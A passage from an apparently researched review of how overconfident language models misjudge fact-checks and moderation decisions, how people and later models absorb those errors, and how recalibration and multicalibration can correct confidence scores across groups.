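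The same loss of accuracy produces more wrong verdicts when a model keeps answering. A ten-point fall in selective accuracy adds about nine wrong verdicts per 100 southern claims at Llama's certainty rate, but only about two at GPT-4o's. The models' weaker knowledge of the Global South would be a bias at any level of confidence, but overconfidence means that people there get wrong answers because of it instead of no answer.

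Differences in accuracy between languages can be small when a model has plenty of text to learn from. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 11 models answered 150 yes-or-no health questions in English and Chinese. They were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, with no significant effect of language. But these were general health questions in two languages with a lot of text online, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately models would judge a local political rumour in Serbian or Hindi.

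### Refusing the wrong claims

Refusing to answer reduces errors only if the model refuses the claims it would get wrong. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, having five models label 61,514 claims in 30 languages as "true", "false" or "no verdict".

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Wrong verdicts per 100 claims |
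|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 30 |

Mixtral gave no verdict on more than a third of the claims and was correct on only slightly more than half of the rest. Llama 3.1 70B was less accurate than the much smaller 8B version, so larger models are not always more accurate.

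GPT-4o made about 15 errors per 100 claims in Saju and colleagues' study and about four per 100 with Qazi and colleagues' fact-checker prompt. One likely reason is that Saju and colleagues kept claims that fact-checkers had rated as partly false or misleading and counted "false" as the right answer for them, while Qazi and colleagues removed such claims. Real posts often mix truth and falsehood, so the higher error rate may be closer to what users would see.

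All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims stated as opinions (65% versus 79% for GPT-4o). But they did not consistently withhold verdicts more often on claims stated as facts, a pattern similar to the narrow range of confidence that Zhang and colleagues found in hate-speech detection.

GPT-3.5's error rate was 50% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, compared with 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Some of this gap could be due to differences in the mix of claims across languages, since economic claims were harder than health claims. After Saju and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, GPT-3.5 was still significantly more likely to misjudge claims in Arabic, Italian and Polish than in English.

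Oddly, GPT-3.5 was more accurate on claims made after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (66%). GPT-4o showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Developers may have updated the models later, or recent claims may have been easier. Saju and colleagues also suggest that the models judge claims partly by how plausible or formal they sound. If so, the models are at particular risk of confidently labeling a true claim false when it sounds strange. Qazi and colleagues found lower accuracy on newer claims, so it is still unclear how a claim's age affects accuracy.

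### Giving the model evidence

A model that doesn't know the answer can look it up. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared how much reasoning, web search and a prepared database help models check facts. They tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". The models could also answer "not enough information".

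The researchers built the database from summaries of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a search program picked the most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. They scored the results with macro F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of that label's claims that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the average over the six labels, and a perfect model scores 1.

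| Set-up | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.26 |
| o1, a reasoning model, from memory | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with six PolitiFact summaries | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search and six summaries | 0.92 |

Evidence helped much more than reasoning, which helped only a little. The effect of web search varied between companies' models, raising GPT-4o mini's score from 0.23 to 0.57 but lowering Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.32 to 0.27. Gemini cited almost no web pages, so it may have made little use of the search.

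The 0.90 score needs a large caveat, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so GPT-4o could do well by finding it and copying the label. That is useful for old rumours that come back, but the score doesn't measure how well the model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. GPT-4o had some of the same help when it searched the web, since it linked to PolitiFact's own article for 46% of claims. The low scores from memory also make the model look worse than it is, because calling a "pants on fire" claim merely "false" counts as an error.

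The models often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing, despite the prompt's instruction to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were not relevant. Sometimes they gave that answer even when the right summary was there. Evidence therefore reduced confident errors mainly by making the models more accurate, and most of the overconfidence remained for claims the database did not cover. A database like this would have more such gaps for countries with few professional fact-checkers.

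Evidence can also introduce a political slant. The sources that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited had high reliability ratings but mostly left-leaning audiences. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether the slant came from the models, the search system or a link between reliability and political leaning among the available sources.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow and expensive, and irrelevant pages can mislead a model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching only when there is reason to doubt the model's own answer. Its method, PCC, uses two signals, probabilistic certainty and consistency.

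The first is certainty. The model judges the claim from memory, and the system adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" and of all tokens that mean "false". The certainty is the difference between the two totals. If "true" gets 0.90 and "false" gets 0.05, the certainty is 0.85.

The second signal is consistency. The model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several more assuming it is false. A separate language model estimates the probability that the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average of these probabilities. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, its explanations will mention Canberra under either assumption and therefore agree. Otherwise, they are more likely to contradict each other.

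The system then chooses one of four routes, depending on whether each signal is above or below a cut-off:

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Answer from memory | Search for evidence on the points where the explanations conflict |
| **Low certainty** | Have the model work out what it doesn't know, then search for that | Search repeatedly until the evidence seems sufficient |

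Wang and colleagues combine certainty and consistency into a single confidence score using their harmonic mean, which is low if either signal is low. A certainty of 0.85 and a consistency of 0.30 give 2 × 0.85 × 0.30 / 1.15, or 0.44, while a plain average would give 0.58.

This score was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24 to 0.13. On HoVER, where each claim requires several facts, it reduced GPT-4o mini's ECE from 0.39 to 0.21, which is still poor. The high initial ECEs are more direct evidence of overconfidence in fact-checking than certainty rates, because ECE measures the gap between stated probability and actual accuracy.

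Better confidence scores also led to better verdicts in most tests. FIRE, the closest competitor, uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. On HoVER, GPT-4o's F1 for false claims was 0.66 with FIRE and 0.76 with PCC. On another set of claims, FELMWK, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.23 to 0.66, while the stronger GPT-4.1 improved only from 0.65 to 0.68. PCC did slightly worse in a few cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HoVER's false claims. It still beat FIRE when both used the same search module, so the confidence score seems to account for part of the gain.

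Claims with high certainty and low consistency are the most relevant to overconfidence. For these claims, searching on the points of conflict gave a macro F1 of 0.66 on SciFact and 0.67 on FELMWK, while a more general search gave 0.58 and 0.55.

PCC has two weaknesses. First, it sets certainty to 1 whenever the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.40, "true" has 0.35 and "False" has 0.20, the totals for the two verdicts differ by only 0.55, but PCC still sets certainty to 1. Second, and more seriously, certainty and consistency can both be high when the model is wrong, as can agreement among repeated samples. If a model repeats a common myth about immigrants under both assumptions, both measures will probably be high, and the system will answer from memory without searching.

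### Grok's verdicts on X

Users on X can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

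On that test, Grok came about as close to a fact-checker's verdict as another fact-checker did. Even an excellent checker could not score much higher than 57.9% against experts who disagree so often, so that figure should not be read as Grok's accuracy. But the experts' disagreement is also a reason for doubt. If two of them would call a post true and the third false, an unqualified "true" from Grok leaves out the dispute, even if it is the better answer.

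Wack and Warren's own data come from January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer from Grok, it called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. Grok therefore gave a firm verdict on 78% of these posts, about twice GPT-4o's rate in *Scaling Truth*, although the two studies used different posts and sorted replies differently.

To check these verdicts, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, a small difference that could be chance. When the two systems gave opposite verdicts, at least one was wrong, so roughly one in six firm verdicts involved an error by Grok or Perplexity. Both systems can also make the same error, which this comparison would not detect.

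Readers often can't check Grok's answers because only 30% of its replies named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence.

Breaking news is harder for language models to fact-check because little reliable evidence exists when people start asking about it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies in the first days of that war and found problems with their accuracy. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) later reviewed replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, and found that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. According to the review, Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. It published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April 2026. For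 many claims in Persian, Grok's access to good evidence may depend on whether Factnameh has checked them yet.

### AI-written Community Notes

X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Notes rarely cover the posts that people ask Grok about. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of these posts, and *Asking Grok* (2026) also found limited overlap in a set of 69,157 posts.

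AI programs now write many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an article whose headline attributes 50% of notes to eight bots. The paper reports that AI writers make the system faster and produce more notes that raters find helpful, and that human raters still decide which notes appear.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence and wrote a note if it judged the evidence sufficient. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was smaller among raters further from the centre, especially on the right.

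X publicly displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap partly to timing, because X let AI programs write notes only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

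None of these figures measures accuracy. Raters' tags suggest that they liked the AI notes for their neutral language and good sources, but a wrong note can have both. The rating system offers some protection against confident errors because people with different political views have to approve a note before the public sees it, whereas Grok's replies appear without this check.

The protection is weaker for true posts. A user who notices that an AI note has discredited an accurate post can rate the note unhelpful or write a note explaining that the post is correct. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes of the second kind on the posts in their data. X shows these notes to other raters but never displays them under the post.

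## How people and later models take over confident errors

A wrong verdict can do harm long after the model has given it. A reader may go on believing it, or a developer may use it as a training label, so that the next model repeats the mistake. High confidence makes both more likely, because neither the reader nor the developer sees a reason to check.

### Headlines that ChatGPT got wrong

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in the journal PNAS in 2024, measured how wrong verdicts affect belief. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, others could click to see that fact-check, and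 others saw one written by a person.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four mislabelled true headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.12 points higher.

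The study's main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. The six headlines above account for most of the drop. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.75 points, which lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.12 points, which raises average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points.

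The second effect suggests that honest doubt may not solve the problem. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, and readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. But this result came from only two headlines, so it could easily depend on those stories or on that wording.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. This doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI, because each human fact-check gave a clear verdict, while ChatGPT gave a correct one for only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also ran the human condition about a year after the others. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

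ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and DeVerna told PsyPost that results may vary with other models (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment that used headlines from the previous six months and a live chatbot that could search the web. Wrong verdicts again changed people's beliefs significantly. The overall result was more favourable than in the PNAS experiment, and the paper suggests that web search, newer headlines and real conversation instead of screenshots may explain the difference.

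In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. The models' explanations helped, except when they were convincingly wrong. A more accurate model will therefore mislead people less often, but people may be no better at resisting its remaining errors.

### What a stated confidence does to people

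In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's answer and stated confidence change people's confidence. "Bias" in the title means overconfidence, not unequal treatment of groups. The researchers generated yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, so that answering them took some reasoning. The table gives results for 2,000 questions that both people and models answered.

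| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% |
| o1 | 81% | 96% |
| People | 66% | 70% |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident. In a second experiment, 1,161 people each answered ten questions and stated their confidence, then could revise their answers and confidence. Before revising, one group saw nothing new, another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw a model's answer and its stated confidence.

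| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

Seeing only the model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy did. When people also saw the model's confidence, their own rose further, without a significant gain in accuracy.

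The worst results came from answers for which the model stated 80% to 90% confidence. Only about half of these were right. People who saw them became no more accurate, but their overconfidence rose by 13 points if they saw only the answer and by 16 points if they also saw the model's confidence. A calibrated model would have reported about 50%, which might have made people more cautious. But most of the increase in overconfidence occurred even when people saw no confidence figure, so correcting the figure might not prevent it.

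Sun and colleagues also built a formal model in which extra overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of better answers if people commit money or effort in proportion to their confidence. They did not test that prediction on real decisions.

### Reviewers who see the model's label

People are most likely to adopt a model's answer when they doubt their own. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, participants who started with above-median confidence hardly changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 27 participants in a reasoning task. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident.

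A content reviewer who doesn't know a community's slang will probably be unsure about a post containing a reclaimed slur and may accept the model's flag. A reviewer from that community would be more likely to overrule it. If a platform employs few such reviewers, human review will be weakest on some of the posts that the model most often gets wrong.

A model's certainty also affects how confident people are in the final decision. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right made even less difference, with averages of about 5.8 after correct advice and 5.7 after incorrect advice. Both differences were statistically significant, but participants had little sense of when the AI had misled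 them.

*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that comes closer to a moderator's job. Participants read 28 conversations between people and a language model and decided whether the last reply was toxic. In one condition they saw an AI's label, "toxic" or "not toxic", and in another they had no help. This design can measure how a label alone affects reviewers. Researchers would have to vary the displayed confidence, with the post and label fixed, to find out whether a reviewer would approve removing the coming-out post more readily at 97% than at 55%.

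### Certainty in different languages

Chatbots often express confidence in words, and the effect of those words varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely" in each answer, and classified these phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

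GPT-4o largely followed each language's habits for expressing certainty. Strong phrases made up 80% of its answers in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English, while 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak. Strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. This is clear overconfidence, because the annotators had reserved "strong" for near-absolute certainty.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. They saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language, with only the opening words of a model's answer. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the model's answer or look up the answer themselves.

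| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is so common in Japanese that a phrase like "I think" is less of a warning. A developer who tuned a fact-checker's hedges on English speakers would overestimate how much those hedges protect Japanese readers.

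Rathi and colleagues estimated the last two rows by multiplying an error rate from exam questions by a reliance rate from trivia questions. The figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. As a share of all answers, reliance on strongly worded errors is about 3% in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese. Japanese speakers may therefore be at no greater risk from these errors than German speakers, but this leaves out weakly worded errors, which Japanese speakers also tend to accept.

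Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. If this holds for fact-checks, a plain "false" from Grok could persuade readers at least as well as "definitely false".

### A complete loop, with faces

A model's bias can also change how people judge cases for themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked sadder or happier on average. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups "sad".

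They traced this increase to noise in the labels. The network reproduced a 3-point tilt towards "sad" when they trained it on accurate labels, but answered "sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt. Always answering "sad" is the best way to match such random labels, for the same reason that a right-or-wrong reward favours always answering "flag". A calibrated model would report a 0.53 probability of "sad", and the tilt would grow from 3 points to 50 only if someone turned that probability into a yes-or-no label. Moderation labels may be vulnerable to the same effect, since Chance and colleagues' annotators barely agreed about slurs against their own communities.

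A new group of 50 people then judged the faces. After each judgment, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% when the other answers came from people. The share of faces they called "sad" before seeing the network's answer also rose, from 50% before they worked with the network to 61% in the last block. People who worked with human answers showed no drift. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants switched in 32% of disagreements, so the AI label alone made people much more willing to change their answers.

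The effect also appeared with social stereotypes. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked white men as most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% of the time afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

These were short laboratory tasks with no language models, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the changes last. But people learned the bias of the network in the face experiment even though it gave its answers without any stated confidence, so better calibration would not have prevented this. Accurate answers might have, because an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate in another task, where they estimated the direction of moving dots.

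### How a confident label reaches the next model

Platforms can train new moderation models on reviewers' decisions, as Meta does, or save money by training them on an existing model's confident labels. The cheaper method can go wrong. In a hypothetical case, a platform has 1,000 harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur.

1. The old model flags 300 of them and clears 200, all with 0.97 confidence. It is unsure about the other 500.
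2. The platform keeps the 500 confident labels as training data and drops the uncertain posts. Now 60% of the training posts carry the label "violating", although none of them breaks a rule.
3. The new model can't tell these posts apart, so it learns to give each one a 0.60 probability of violating. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels all 1,000 as violating.
4. The developer then trains the new model further with a right-or-wrong reward based on the same labels. This pushes its confidence in "violating" towards 1, and the platform starts to remove the posts automatically.

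If the test labels also come from the old model, the new model will look fairly accurate, because repeating the old model's mistakes counts as being correct.

Human review of the uncertain posts helps, but it doesn't correct the 300 wrong labels. Suppose reviewers label the other 500 posts correctly and the platform adds them to the training data. The share labelled "violating" falls to 30%, so the new model gives each post 0.30 and flags none of them. With fewer reviewed posts, that share could still be high enough for the new model to flag them. If the old model had given its 300 mistaken flags a confidence of 0.60, the platform could have sent them all to reviewers before training on them. The wrong labels come from the old model's bias, but they enter the training data without review because the model is overconfident.

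Glickman and Sharot observed the amplification in step 3 with human labels and pictures of faces. The other steps in the example are only calculated, and real models can usually tell at least some of the posts apart. How much error a platform's models inherit would depend on how many unreviewed labels the platform uses and how it mixes them with human ones.

### Biased estimates of how much content breaks the rules

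Platforms also use labels to estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks a rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. The company samples content, has a language model label it, and weights each item by its views. It doesn't use these labels to remove anything.

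Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the share of violating content that the model catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The measured prevalence is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

If 0.1% of views go to violating content, the model catches 90% of it, and the false positive rate *f* is also 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. This formula counts labels without using the model's confidence in them, so false positives distort the estimate even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

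Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true prevalence:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}.$$

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the model's errors could be mistaken for a real trend. It checks the error rates against human labels on a random subsample. Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives are rarely harmless content and are usually borderline under the policy.

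Applying the same correction to all content can fail when error rates differ between groups. Suppose 0.1% of posts about group A and 0.1% of posts about group B are violations, and the model catches 90% of them in each group, but its false-positive rate is 0.05% for A and 0.30% for B. Measured prevalence is then 0.14% for A and 0.39% for B, almost three times as high. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate gives about −0.04% for A, which is impossible, and 0.24% for B. A platform that lowered its removal cut-off for posts about B in response to this false difference would wrongly remove more of them.

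Standard corrections to prevalence estimates assume that error rates stay the same from one population to another. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption fails when the mix of content changes. It proves that multicalibration, which means calibration for each kind of content and not just on average, is enough to remove the resulting bias. In a simulation, the error of standard methods grew with the size of the change, while a multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in an LLM's classification of political texts from four countries. Neither application involved moderation, but a platform that compares countries or communities faces the same statistical problem.

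Overconfidence matters more when a platform averages scores as if they were probabilities to estimate prevalence. In one simulation in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), the true prevalence was 20%. The estimate was 39.7% without calibration and 20.4% with scores calibrated on a labelled sample.

More accurate labels don't necessarily give better estimates of differences between groups. Researchers who lack data on people's race sometimes infer it from surnames and neighbourhoods. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports that adding answers from Google's Gemini to a calibrated version of this method raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. Yet every calibrated version that used a language model gave more biased estimates of two racial gaps among voters than the original, uncalibrated method did. Calibration increased the bias even without a language model, so the models were not the only cause. An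 auditor who infers users' race before comparing removal rates could likewise get more biased estimates from more accurate labels.

Small errors also matter when platforms use prevalence to judge product changes. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an experiment in which a cheaper surrogate model detected a drop of 0.16 percentage points from a baseline of about 3.8%. A single measurement by a language model would have been too imprecise to detect it. Repeating the measurement daily reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that is the same every day. Suppose a measuring model wrongly flags harmless posts with reclaimed slurs 10 percentage points more often than other harmless posts. If a new ranking system reduced harmless posts with reclaimed slurs from 3% of views to 1.4%, measured prevalence would fall by 0.16 points with no change in violations. The platform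 would record an improvement in safety, although it had only made harmless posts by people who reclaim slurs harder to find.

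## Recalibration and group-aware training

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of each score by one number, the temperature *T*. This lowered calibration error for every model in Hu's tests. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. To choose *T*, the developer takes a set of labelled posts and finds the value that minimises the average of −ln *p* for the correct labels, the same penalty that pretraining uses.

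A single temperature for all content can't correct calibration errors concentrated in one group. In the earlier example, a model gives every decision a confidence of 0.90, but it is right on 92% of comparison posts, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 72% of posts about a minority group. The right temperature is 0.90 for the comparison posts and 2.33 for the posts about the minority group. But overall accuracy is 90%, so the best single temperature is 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged. Using 2.33 everywhere would correct the confidences for posts about the minority group but make the model underconfident by 0.20 on all the others.

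More flexible corrections have the same limit. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve that maps each score to the share of posts with that score that break the rules. Both use only the score, so two posts that score 0.90 get the same corrected score whichever group they mention.

Errors cancel out this way in real language models. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured LLaMA-65B's calibration on exam questions in 57 subjects. The model's overall expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than its ECE in most individual subjects, because overconfidence in some offset underconfidence in others.

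### Correcting one group and score range at a time

Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate within every group on a list, at every score. If posts about Muslims with a score of 0.8 are on the list, 80% of them should break the rules. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed this as a protection against discrimination and proved that an efficient algorithm can achieve it for any collection of large groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a basic version:

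1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on.
2. For every combination of group and score, subtract the score from the share of posts that really break the rules.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of all posts, and add the gap to the scores of those posts.
4. Round again and go back to step 2, until the remaining gaps are within a chosen tolerance.

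The algorithm has to repeat because groups overlap. Suppose 200 comments that mention Muslims score 0.80, and 120 of them are toxic. The algorithm lowers all 200 to 0.60. But 40 of these comments also mention women, and 30 of the 40 are toxic, so it raises those 40 to 0.75. The other 160 include 90 toxic comments, or 56%, so it lowers their score again, to 0.55.

The process eventually ends. Correcting a combination that contains a share *w* of all posts and has a gap of Δ reduces the mean squared error over all posts by *w*Δ². Rounding adds a little error back, but squared error can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of large corrections are possible.

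Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change labels, for example by lowering a group's scores from 0.60 to 0.40. But it applies the same correction to all posts that share a group and a score. If a harmless post about coming out and an attack on gay people both score 0.97, their scores will still be equal afterward. And if base rates differ between groups, error rates can remain unequal even when the scores are calibrated for every group.

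### How much the group information adds

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to language models' confidence. They asked each model whether its answer to a question was correct and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the starting score. Questions don't come with group labels, so the researchers grouped similar questions automatically or had the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was about mathematics.

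The basic algorithm overfitted because some combinations contained so few examples that its corrections reflected random variation. The improved version corrects wider ranges, such as all scores above a certain value. It also fits a line instead of adding a constant, and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls. The table shows the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy for four topics.

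| Topic | Uncorrected | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration | Scaling without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

Scaling without group information achieved nearly all of the improvement. The starting scores were so far off in most topics that one general correction helped almost everywhere.

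Standard calibration may not be enough for demographic groups. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested confidence in the claims of model-written biographies. Standard calibration worked over the whole set but failed for subgroups defined by attributes such as whether the text described a man or a woman. Adding subgroup information consistently improved calibration within these subgroups.

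In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they help. On tabular data, such as census records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated for each group too, and multicalibration added little. It helped more with images and text. One of their text datasets was Civil Comments, about 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers labelled for toxicity and mentions of identity groups. Hansen's team trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to detect the toxic ones.

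| Correction | Uses group information | Overall ECE | Worst group's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| Newer multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| Isotonic regression | No | 0.002 | 0.032 |

The best result for the worst-off group came from a correction that ignored groups, possibly because comments that mention an identity get mid-range scores more often than other comments. If the model's mid-range scores are off for everyone, a single correction curve will help these groups most. The averages cover only three random splits of the data, so the ranking of the three corrections is uncertain, but nothing here suggests that group information was necessary. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying an ordinary correction first and then checking the worst group's error. *Augmented Feature Boosting for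 Multicalibration* (2026) also notes that ordinary calibration sometimes gives better results by group, and suggests that the repeated rounding is one reason multicalibration is hard to use.

Newer algorithms avoid the rounding and seem to work better. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, add up many small decision trees, each of which can split the data once by score and once by group. On Civil Comments with DistilBERT, their method reduced the worst group's error, measured by a smoothed version of ECE, from 0.119 to 0.025. Two older algorithms reduced it to between 0.037 and 0.091, depending on the rounding. Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with isotonic regression. Before correction, their model had twice the worst-group error of Hansen and colleagues' model, so the final figures from the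 two studies aren't comparable.

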